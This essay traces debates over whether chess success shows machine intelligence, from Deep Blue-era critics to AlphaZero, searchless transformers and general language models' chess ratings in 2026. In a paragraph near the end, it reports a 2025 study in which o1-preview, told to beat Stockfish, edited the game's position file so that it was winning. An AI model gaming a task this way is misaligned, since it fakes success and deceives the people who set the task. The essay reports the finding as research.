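McCorduck's word "chorus" describes a group, which makes it hard to prove that anyone moved the goalposts. If one person says in 1950 that chess requires thought, and another says in 1997 that it doesn't, the group's opinion has changed even though neither person's has. Shannon had only reported general opinion in 1950, and few of the people who held it then were being interviewed about Deep Blue. To show that someone moved the goalposts, one has to know what that person said earlier. One also has to know whether any chess result could have counted against their view, because if none could, they had no need to change their standard when Deep Blue won.

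| Person | Earlier position | Position in 1996–97 | Could a chess result have counted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hofstadter | A program that can beat anyone will have general intelligence (1979) | Chess does not require thought | Yes. A champion program with wider interests would have supported him |
| Searle | Running a program is never enough for understanding (1980) | Chess is mathematically trivial | No |
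| Simon | A computer will be champion within ten years (1957) | Deep Blue thinks | Hardly. He credited much weaker programs with some thought |
| McDermott | Computers will need many more years to challenge the best players (1996) | Deep Blue is a "little bit" intelligent | Yes for his forecast, no for his view of intelligence |
| McCarthy | Search will probably beat the champion but has taught little about intelligence (1989) | The same | Yes. A champion that examined few positions would have impressed him |

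Of the five, only Hofstadter had made the claim that Deep Blue refuted, so only he had to give it up. He gave it up in February 1996, when Kasparov had just won and there was no lost match to explain away. He said he had been wrong about chess, though he could have protected the prediction by saying he had meant only programs that understand the game. Some people had never believed the prediction. Davis recalled that it seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, "if memory serves", though he allowed that hindsight might be deceiving him.

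The charge of changing the standard after the fact fits Hofstadter better on the status of chess. According to The Spokesman-Review, his book had treated chess as a creative pursuit with the same open-ended standard of excellence as music or literature. After machines became good at chess, he ranked it below both. But he made this change openly, and the machines had given him a reason for it by showing that a player can win without understanding.

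Searle kept the same standard throughout, and no performance, in chess or anything else, could have met it. In his "Chinese room" argument of 1980, a person who follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese can produce good answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding, however good the results. He applied the same reasoning to chess, comparing its progress to that of pocket calculators. Early calculators, he told the newspaper, would divide 10 by 3, multiply the result by 3 and show 9.999999. Later ones were built with tricks to avoid this, but nobody thinks they have started to understand division.

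Simon, who is usually presented as consistent, went on calling chess programs thinkers but came to rank chess lower than he once had. In 1958 he and his co-authors wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. In August 1997, in their half of the article by Seirawan and colleagues, he and Munakata sorted the tasks that machines perform into simple, moderately difficult and very difficult. They put playing chess against grandmasters toward the upper end of "moderately difficult", because the domain is well defined, and kept the top class for harder problems. This lower ranking fits the AI effect, even though Simon thought the machine was intelligent.

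McDermott misjudged how fast programs would improve, which someone could do without any view about what chess requires. His standard for intelligence was breadth, which a machine could meet, though not by winning more games of chess. He thought computers with sensors and grippers might seem alive before they seemed intelligent, like a weird kind of animal that happens to be good at chess.

### McCarthy and the king's walk

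McCarthy has the clearest record of the five. After Levy won their bet in 1978, McCarthy declined to call brute-force programs intelligent. In notes for a lecture in November 1988, he shared Kronrod's hope that chess would be the fruit fly of artificial intelligence, but said that the results had often been disappointing and that computer chess had become more of a sport. He repeated this in print nearly nine years later, after the rematch.

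McCarthy also expected the machines to win. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989), he thought it plausible that known techniques and faster hardware, probably including special chess hardware, would beat the world champion under normal match conditions within ten years. Deep Blue did so eight years later, using special chips. McCarthy had therefore discounted the significance of the victory before it happened. He also named an achievement that would have impressed him. He believed that programs could search thousands or even millions of times more efficiently, and he proposed contests in which the winner would be the program that solved a chess problem by looking at the fewest positions.

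An experiment McCarthy ran in May 1989 shows what he wanted. At the world computer chess championship in Edmonton, he asked some competitors to give their programs the king-and-pawn position that Berliner had used in 1974 to show that programs lacked a plan. All the programs solved it, in 3 to 20 seconds. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) explained that they solved it by brute force, with a good deal of help from stored positions, because so few pieces could move that the same positions kept coming up.

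He was still not satisfied, because a person solves the problem differently. The player decides to walk White's king around the pawns and capture one of them from behind. Black's king has to stay within a group of eight squares to stop another White pawn from becoming a queen. As long as it does, the player can ignore its exact moves. The plan wins the pawn in at most 10 moves. If the king started further away and needed 14, a person would find the problem no harder, but a program that searches move by move would have more work to do for each extra move.

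McCarthy's reason for asking more of chess programs was unrelated to denying machines credit, although his request could look like a small case of moving the goalposts. Berliner had offered a position that programs could not solve, and after they solved it, McCarthy asked for a method whose computation does not grow with the length of the king's walk. Anyone can test for that by moving the king further back. He wanted such a method because most problems outside chess are too large for a program that has to try everything.

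### What researchers said in 1991

Other researchers besides McCarthy discounted chess early. In 1991 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, a leading meeting in the field, held a panel on what chess was still good for. The chairman, Robert Levinson, complained that colleagues did not appreciate computer chess. He blamed this partly on its success: "brute force works, why work on anything else?"

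David Wilkins of SRI International called his contribution to the paper by Levinson and colleagues "Chess Was Good for AI Research". He had used chess in his own research and credited it with search techniques and other ideas that had spread to the rest of the field. But he thought faster hardware had made chess a less fertile subject, because the game is small enough for brute force. He thought gaining the last few hundred rating points would be of little interest to AI, "except for the psychological impact" of beating the world champion, an impact Deep Blue had six years later.

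Wilkins suggested two replacements for chess. One was go, where he thought a successful program would have to plan, pursue goals and reason visually. The other was a tournament in which the programs receive the rules only when the match begins. The organizers could use an ordinary chessboard and pieces but announce then how each piece moves and captures, where it starts and what the object of the game is. Nobody could then spend years tuning an evaluation function by hand, as Deep Blue's team went on to do. Wilkins credited many of these ideas to Barney Pell, who was planning such a tournament.

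Regular competitions of this kind began in 2005. Wilkins had expected brute-force methods to be at a disadvantage, but from 2007 the winners mostly relied on playing out thousands of more or less random games from the current position and choosing the move that did best on average. This takes a lot of computing and no understanding of the particular game. The method is more general than a chess program, but it works only for games that somebody can describe in a few lines of logic.

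The two panelists from the University of Alberta disagreed about how soon the champion would lose. Jonathan Schaeffer believed that conventional methods would be inadequate to win a match "for a long time to come". He wrote that it was still very easy to set up a position that even a computer 1,000 times faster could not make sense of. Deep Blue won six years later at about 270 times the speed of Deep Thought, though it also had much more chess knowledge. Tony Marsland expected the champion to lose an informal game within ten years and a 12-game match within 25. He compared the coming defeat to the time when trains began to outrun people, and thought the defeat would make researchers more curious about how human players find good moves with so little search.

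Schaeffer expected a champion program to need better ways of handling knowledge, and the result surprised him. His error is useful evidence because his prediction could be tested, but he had not claimed that the program would need general intelligence. Neither had Levinson, who was working on a more humanlike program called Morph. Morph looked only one ply ahead and judged each position by patterns it had learned from its own games, without being given even the information that pieces have value. Three months after finishing it, Levinson reported encouraging signs but no strong play.

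Ken Thompson, who had built Belle and had good reason to defend computer chess, reached a similar view. In *Foreword* (Thompson, 1990), he mentioned the hope that go would become the fruit fly of artificial intelligence "where chess has failed".

So people did not invent their low opinion of chess as an excuse in May 1997, but what machines could do may still have influenced it. By 1991 Deep Thought had beaten grandmasters, and everyone on the panel knew it. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* dates the field's loss of interest in chess to the 1970s, when brute-force programs began to dominate. If researchers did change their standard for chess, they did so gradually during that period.

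Researchers had learned in those years that searching a few plies deeper could make up for a great deal of missing chess knowledge. That is a reason to think less of chess as a test, and it would not have applied to a program that won by examining 44 positions, as de Groot's master did. A critic could call this earlier shift a change of standard after the fact too, but it rested on what researchers had learned about how machines won, and not only on the wins.

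### Go, tax forms, music and literature

Paul Saffo was making fun of such tests when he asked in 1996 what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, but his two suggestions are easy to check. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best go players in the world, 4–1. It used neural networks, which are programs that adjust millions of numerical settings in response to examples. One network had learned from strong players' games which moves were worth considering, and another estimated who was winning. A search then concentrated on the promising lines. AlphaGo examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue had, so those who said go would need different methods were right. But it could do nothing except play go, so the argument against treating chess as proof of general intelligence also applies to go.

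McCarthy had also thought that a go program would have to divide the board into groups of stones. AlphaGo won without having this step built in. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a later program that plays better than any person. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, mostly by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until too late. People can learn to win the same way. Judging whether a group of stones is safe is the sort of thing McCarthy had in mind, so he may have been right that understanding go requires thinking in groups, even if beating the champion does not.

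Saffo's other test was a computer that could fill in a tax return without triggering an audit. In 1996, shops already sold programs that asked the user questions and filled in the forms. The IRS has audited well under 1 percent of individual returns in recent years, so nearly any competent program would pass. A harder version would involve messy records and judgment about unclear rules, but Saffo didn't ask for that.

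Hofstadter's examples, music and literature, were serious, and he had already written about music in 1979, so he did not pick it to replace chess. In another of that year's ten speculations, he wrote that a program would compose beautiful music, but not soon, because it would first need emotions as complex as ours. By the 1990s he was testing that belief. The composer David Cope had written a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), which analyzed a composer's works and recombined their elements into new pieces. Hofstadter played a music faculty a real piece by Chopin and one of EMI's imitations. To his shock, many of them mistook each for the other. EMI had no emotions and could do nothing but compose. "I was terrified by EMI," he told a meeting at Google in 2014, as Melanie Mitchell recalls in her book.

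Newer systems have gone much further. In a survey of 9,000 people that the streaming company Deezer published in November 2025, 97 percent failed to identify which of three tracks were machine-made. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024) that readers, most of them not experts, correctly distinguished a language model's poems from those of ten famous poets 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon included expert readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). The experts strongly preferred passages by trained writers when the models worked only from instructions and examples. After a model was trained further on a particular author's complete works, the experts preferred its passages.

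These experiments measure how well a machine imitates an existing style in a song, a poem or a page of prose. Hofstadter required that the composer have lived and felt something, which a listener can't determine from the music. He could therefore have insisted that no machine has passed, but he didn't. Doing so would have made his standard for music as safe from refutation as Searle's standard for understanding.

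### Hofstadter's change of mind

At first he stood by what he had said about chess. In a January 2007 interview, he said he would not have predicted that a "rather boring" program would beat the world champion, but that this didn't matter because one had. He still thought that such a program had no intelligence and nothing like human thoughts. A car that had driven itself across the Nevada desert also seemed to him closer to a thermostat than to a mind.

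His comments in a 2013 profile, excerpted in The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), were harsher. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he said, since one could learn nothing from the machine about how Kasparov sees a board. He recalled that even as a beginner in the field, he had thought it obvious that he should avoid such "trickery". These comments fit the passage in Chapter X much better than the prediction in Chapter XIX.

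EMI had made him see that there was more than one way to react when a machine succeeds. In an essay about the program, he feared he might have to conclude that Chopin, music, or the human mind was shallower than he had thought. With chess, he had decided that the game was shallow, which left his opinion of the mind intact. Someone who always downgrades the task in this way exemplifies the AI effect.

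Language models changed Hofstadter's view of the human mind. These programs are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and he had been a prominent critic of the early ones. In Game Thinking TV's *Gödel, Escher, Bach author Doug Hofstadter on the state of AI today* (2023), he said it was traumatic to have some of his core beliefs about the world collapse. He now thought the mind was less mysterious and less impenetrably complex than he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

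Hofstadter was completely surprised that signals in the models pass through the network in only one direction. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, which collects extracts from the interview and readers' comments, quotes him as saying he would never have thought "deep thinking" could come out of such a network. His own theory explains the self as a kind of loop. One of the comments points to work showing that these networks can also be described as looping. A model produces its text piece by piece, and each new piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the whole process feeds back on itself even though a single pass does not. That may save some of his theory, but he admitted he had been wrong without waiting for such a defense, and he called himself naive.

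Hofstadter still had reservations about AI. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning that it is "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience of the world beyond text as perfectly reliable authorities on it. His warning is about whether to trust these systems, and it could apply to a thinking being too.

By June 2025 Hofstadter's worry extended to all of current AI. In an exchange with Horgan, *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (2025), he compared humanity to a driver who speeds up as the fog thickens. In about 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", which asked whether our successors would still count as "us". He changed the date to 2093 a few years later, and by the time of the exchange he was wondering whether to change it to 2033.

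## Do later chess programs and general-purpose models change the verdict?

Deep Blue relied on an enormous search and on chess knowledge that people had built into its chips. Twenty years later, DeepMind built a chess program that learned its own knowledge and searched far less, so it was reasonable to ask again whether the best chess depends on something like human pattern recognition. Since then, language models not designed for chess have begun to play it. Hofstadter had predicted that unbeatable chess would require general intelligence, and these models make it possible to test the converse, whether general ability leads to strong chess.

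### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero started in 2017 with the rules of chess and no human games. For any position, its neural network produced a probability for each legal move, higher for more promising moves, and a forecast of the result. Both were worthless at first. They improved because the program kept repeating the same cycle:

1. It played games against itself, searching before each move.
2. It adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search had preferred and the results of the games.
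3. It played again with the adjusted network, which made the search better and so produced better examples.

David Silver and colleagues, who built AlphaZero, reported that it played about 44 million games in one nine-hour training run on thousands of specialized chips. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play 182,500, so AlphaZero did not learn the way a person does.

Its search, called Monte Carlo tree search, grows the game tree one position at a time. Each step follows the most attractive line from the current position, adds a new position at the end and has the network score it. That score then counts toward the average of every move along the line. A move's attractiveness is its average so far plus a bonus of roughly *P*√*N* / (1 + *n*). Here *P* is the probability that the network gave the move, *N* is the number of steps that have passed through the position,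 and *n* is the number that continued with this move. Suppose 100 steps have passed through a position with three legal moves, and scores run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win (the numbers are made up):

| Move | Network's probability | Steps so far | Average score | Bonus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.39 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

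The search tries B next, although A has the better average. C's bonus grows with √*N*, so if the totals for A and B settled at about 0.6, the search would return to C after about 900 steps. The formula only postpones C, which an ordinary selective program might have discarded permanently.

In 2018 Silver and colleagues published the results of a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, a leading program that used alpha-beta pruning and a handwritten evaluation function. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero had won 28 games and drawn 72 in an earlier match of 100, but chess programmers objected to the conditions, which included a fixed minute for every move and little memory for stored positions. The longer match used ordinary clocks. Its score corresponds to a lead of about 50 rating points,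 half the lead that the first match suggested.

In three minutes, AlphaZero could examine about 11 million positions (60,000 a second), Deep Blue could examine 36 billion, and a grandmaster considers fewer than a thousand. AlphaZero replaced most of the calculation with pattern recognition, but it still examined at least ten thousand times as many positions as a grandmaster.

So learned recognition is a very good way to play chess, but strong chess doesn't require it, because the version of Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero was already far stronger than any human player. Alpha-beta search has since regained the lead, with some help from learned recognition. In 2020 Stockfish's programmers added a small neural network to score positions, and a program may now need learned patterns to compete with other programs. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings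 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. These ratings come from games between programs and can't be compared with human ones.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that they could detect many human chess concepts in the internal activity of AlphaZero's neural network. I. J. Good had expected a strong program to need such concepts, and AlphaZero learned some of them without anyone programming them in.

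AlphaZero was also a narrow system. DeepMind used the same fairly general method for chess, go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but trained a new network for each game, so the chess program could play only chess.

### Grandmaster play without explicit search

A later DeepMind experiment removed the search altogether. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games played on Lichess. They had Stockfish score every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, producing 15.3 billion scores, which would take a single processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the scores from the position alone. The largest had 270 million parameters.

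The program has the network rate each legal move once, then plays the one with the best predicted chance of winning. In a typical position that means about 30 ratings, fewer than the 44 positions that one of de Groot's masters considered. The program would have done well in McCarthy's proposed contest for examining the fewest positions.

In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. *Stop Regressing* (2024), a related study, reports that the network did better on 10,000 chess puzzles than AlphaZero's network did without search. With an improved training method, it did as well as AlphaZero did with 400 steps of search.

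Ruoss and colleagues also described the network's weaknesses. It receives only the current position, so it can't detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which allows the opponent to claim a draw. In an easily won position, it predicts a chance of winning near 99 percent for almost every move, so it may choose among them aimlessly without finishing the game. Berliner had seen the same aimlessness in programs of the 1970s. The team therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the five best all had predictions that high, so the program still used some search.

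Ruoss and colleagues' model had a rating of 2299 against other programs, lower than its rating against people. The researchers suggested that people resign hopeless games, while programs play on and give the model more chances to make mistakes. They also suggested that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, because people and programs rarely play each other.

The network couldn't have memorized its answers, because a game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before. It had compressed the results of Stockfish's searches into a form of recognition that works on new positions. That recognition may include some looking ahead. Erik Jenner and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that Leela's network represents likely later moves in a line, even when no search is running. Dreyfus's distinction between seeing ("zeroing in")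 and calculating ("counting out") is less sharp in these networks than he made it.

Recognition also helps where search used to fail. A fortress is an arrangement of pieces that the weaker side can defend forever. A program that only searches tends to overrate the stronger side, because the pieces can move back and forth for longer than it can search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) shows a fortress position in which the network finds the only move that draws and correctly scores the position as a draw. This is the chess counterpart of Hofstadter's MU puzzle, but the network gets the right answer without any overview of what it is doing, much as a person may recognize a fortress from having seen others.

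These networks still depend on the chess they have seen. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a similar one on Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in shuffled order. The network kept making legal moves and adapted its strategy somewhat, but it was weaker than programs that search. This is a milder version of what happened to Chase and Simon's master, whose chunks were of little use on random boards. Like Deep Blue, these networks can only play chess.

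### Language models learn to make legal moves

Language models are trained on text that includes many records of chess games, and predicting the next item in a record means predicting a move. In *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (Slate Star Codex, 2020), Scott Alexander described his game against GPT-2, an early model that two enthusiasts had trained further on game records. Both sides blundered, and Alexander, who rarely played, won. A stronger player wrote in the comments that the model seemed to keep up by memorizing common openings. Alexander relayed a suggestion that he had done well because his bad moves took the model outside its training data.

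By 2023, memorized openings could no longer fully explain how well some language models played chess. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini gave a model the heading of an imaginary game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, followed by the moves so far, and had it predict the next move. It played remarkably well over a few dozen games, in positions that had never occurred online. It had no picture of the board, so it had to track the pieces from the list of moves. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* puts OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at a rating of about 1800 to 2000 when prompted correctly. Most chat models of the time were much worse and often made illegal moves.

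In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena with a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes a launch announcement as saying that the models did "not very well". Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes knockout matches of up to four games, won by the first model to reach 2.5 points. The models received the position as text and could reason at length before moving. Chessdom quotes the organizers' rules as "no tools, no move validation". After an illegal move, a model had three more attempts before it lost the game.

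Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, forfeited all four of its games in this way. OpenAI's o3 won the tournament, beating Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Carlsen, who commented on the final, rated o3 at about 1200 and Grok 4 at about 800.

Studies from the same year help separate bad chess from other failures. In *ChessArena* (2025), o3 gave a legal move only 47 percent of the time in one setting where it wasn't given a list of legal moves. But the program running the game couldn't read 51 percent of its answers, and about 97 percent of the readable ones were legal. The Chinese model Doubao gave a legal move 98 percent of the time with a list and 74 percent without one. No language model ranked above Maia-1100, a program that imitates human players rated around 1100.

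In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) estimated the best language model's rating at 758 on the Chess.com scale, about the level of an average online player. They pointed out that language models did far better at mathematics and programming.

These scores were soon out of date. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Game Arena ratings, and *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported a significant improvement over the previous generation. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, wrote that language models use pattern recognition and "intuition" to narrow the search, as people do. His evidence was that the models' written reasoning mentions familiar ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. This shows that the models can use the vocabulary of chess, but it is weaker evidence about how they find their moves.

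### How strong are the models of late 2026?

ChessBench LLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* estimates ratings from games among language models and against programs of known strength. These are some of its entries from mid-November 2026:

| Player | Released | Rating | 95 percent interval | Games | Moves legal at first try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium reasoning) | Nov. 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
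| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | Feb. 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Sept. 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | Nov. 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Sept. 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | April 2026 | 501 | 359–643 | 55 | 96.8% |
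| Random legal moves | – | 400 (fixed) | – | 2,003 | 100% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's estimated rating of 2243 is on the Lichess scale, which runs higher than official ones. ChessBench LLM estimates that it corresponds to about 2132 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. US ratings are usually a little higher than FIDE ratings, so the estimate falls at or just below the US master level of 2200. But it is based on only 13 games, and the top entry on a list of more than a hundred probably owes something to luck. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest general models, is not on the list.

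Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) got similar results in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, in which each model played four games against each of eight chess programs. On the Lichess scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201, GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 and a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 1822. The median holder of the FIDE Master title, which ranks below grandmaster, is rated 2470 in fast games on Lichess. Gemini 3.1 Pro would be expected to score about 18 points in 100 games against such a player.

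The two sources give Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly the same rating but differ by almost 500 points on GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap may be due to the amount of reasoning, since Sol's games often cost more than $15 each in the experiment, compared with a recorded average of at least $1.20 on the list. Differences in opponents and in how the board was presented may also contribute.

As of November 2026, general-purpose models playing unaided have not clearly reached master level, though the best are close enough that a few dozen more games might settle the question. They already play far better than most people. None has met the 1983 standard if that means a master's rating earned over at least 24 tournament games, as it did for Belle.

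The low ratings mostly come from illegal moves. A model that makes a legal move 95 percent of the time completes 40 moves without an illegal one in only about 13 percent of games, whereas a program that picks legal moves at random never forfeits. In the ChessBench LLM game log for 5 March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 checkmated the random player in 19 moves in one game and forfeited another after 16. At 99.5 percent, a model completes 40 legal moves in about 82 percent of games, so illegal moves no longer explain why the leading models lose.

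GPT-5.1 plays much better when it reasons at length before answering, with a rating of 1430 compared with 487 when it answers at once. While reasoning, a model can write out possible replies and reject a move that fails, which is a slow form of search in words.

Chess strength follows general ability only loosely. GPT-5.5 came out a year after o3 and is more capable at most things, but it is rated 501 on the list, compared with 1334 for o3. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is far behind any current model in general ability but still ranks above GPT-5.6 Sol at chess. The contrast is most striking for GPT-6 Astra, which plays chess like a good club player. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it scores 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems.

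The chess ratings of general-purpose language models are evidence that general ability doesn't automatically bring master-level chess, not that a general model couldn't acquire it. Chess skill isn't a measure of general intelligence in people either. Excellent mathematicians who haven't practiced chess lose to children who have. A language model may see millions of game records in training, but its makers usually reward it for other tasks, and it doesn't improve from one game to the next unless they train it again.

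### Using an engine, writing one or containing one

All these ratings are for models that choose their own moves. A model that can run other programs could send each position to Stockfish and play the move it returns. It would then beat every human player, but its rating would reflect Stockfish's chess ability, not its own.

A model could also write a chess program. Shannon's design is in textbooks and is much smaller than many programs that current models write, so GPT-6 Astra could probably write an engine that easily beats the model itself. Hsu similarly designed Deep Blue's chips while knowing little about chess. General intelligence is very useful for building a strong chess player, but the builder doesn't need to be good at chess, and the program doesn't need to be good at engineering.

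A third possibility is to put a chess network inside a language model. Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen, which connects Leela's network to a small general-purpose language model through layers that let the language model use Leela's internal representation of the board. They first trained these layers on simple questions, such as which pieces could give check. They then improved Queen's explanations in repeated rounds. In each round, Queen explained the positions after three promising moves, another language model combined those explanations into one for the original position, and Queen trained on the results that led to better lines of play. Stockfish checked the moves throughout.

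After seven rounds, Queen's rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's Lichess rating. It plays without explicit search, and it could give reasons for its moves in ordinary sentences.

Most of the model's chess ability comes from Leela's network, which is rated 2987 on its own. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced that network with a written list of the pieces early in training, the model lost all 32 games and was rated 514. The fair comparison is with the complete model at the same stage, which was rated 1782, or 1,268 points higher. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) instead compares 514 with the finished model's 2697 and concludes that the network is worth 2,183 points.

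Novaknown has a better point about the explanations, which no human player judged. GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, and it rated its own explanations highest for using chess concepts correctly, at 3.61 out of 5, compared with 2.76 for Queen's. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that Queen sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board. Queen finds better moves than the large general models but is worse at explaining the ideas behind them.

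### Chess and poetry in one program

In June 2022 Alexander compared Hofstadter's imagined program, which might prefer poetry to chess, with the machines that people had actually built. His essay *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* replied to the psychologist Gary Marcus, who held that language models lacked "cognitive models of the world" (SSC Podcast, 2022). Alexander wrote that instead of Hofstadter's poet the world had got Deep Blue, which couldn't even play checkers. He thought it even worse that programs now existed that could switch between poetry and chess and still seemed like "a clever parlor trick" (reprinted in *Douglas Hofstadter*, part of Scene Wiki's index to his blog).

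Alexander remembered the prediction as being about a program that could beat a grandmaster. Deep Thought would have refuted that version in 1988. Hofstadter had written about a program that could beat anyone, and no machine yet does that and also discusses poetry out of its own general ability, because the models that can discuss poetry lose to strong human players and the programs that beat everyone can't talk. A language model connected to Stockfish can do both, but only because people, or the model, joined two systems that each work without the other.

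A weaker version of his program exists. GPT-6 Astra can play a respectable game of chess, explain a sonnet and answer the questions about bishops and checkmate that Davis said were beyond Deep Blue, though nobody built it for any one of these tasks. It also helps to solve open problems in mathematics, so "parlor trick", a defensible description of earlier models in 2022, doesn't fit it.

Hofstadter also expected such a program to be able to step outside the game. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues gave language models access to a computer and told them to win against Stockfish. They report that OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes stepped outside the game by editing the file that stored the position so that it was winning. Deep Blue could not have done this. But o1-preview was a weak chess player, so its ability to leave the game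 came from its general training, not from mastery of chess.

Language models lack the predicted temperament. A model will write that chess bores it if a user asks it to play a bored grandmaster, but it is following an instruction. When a model stops a game early without being asked to, it is usually because it has made an illegal move.
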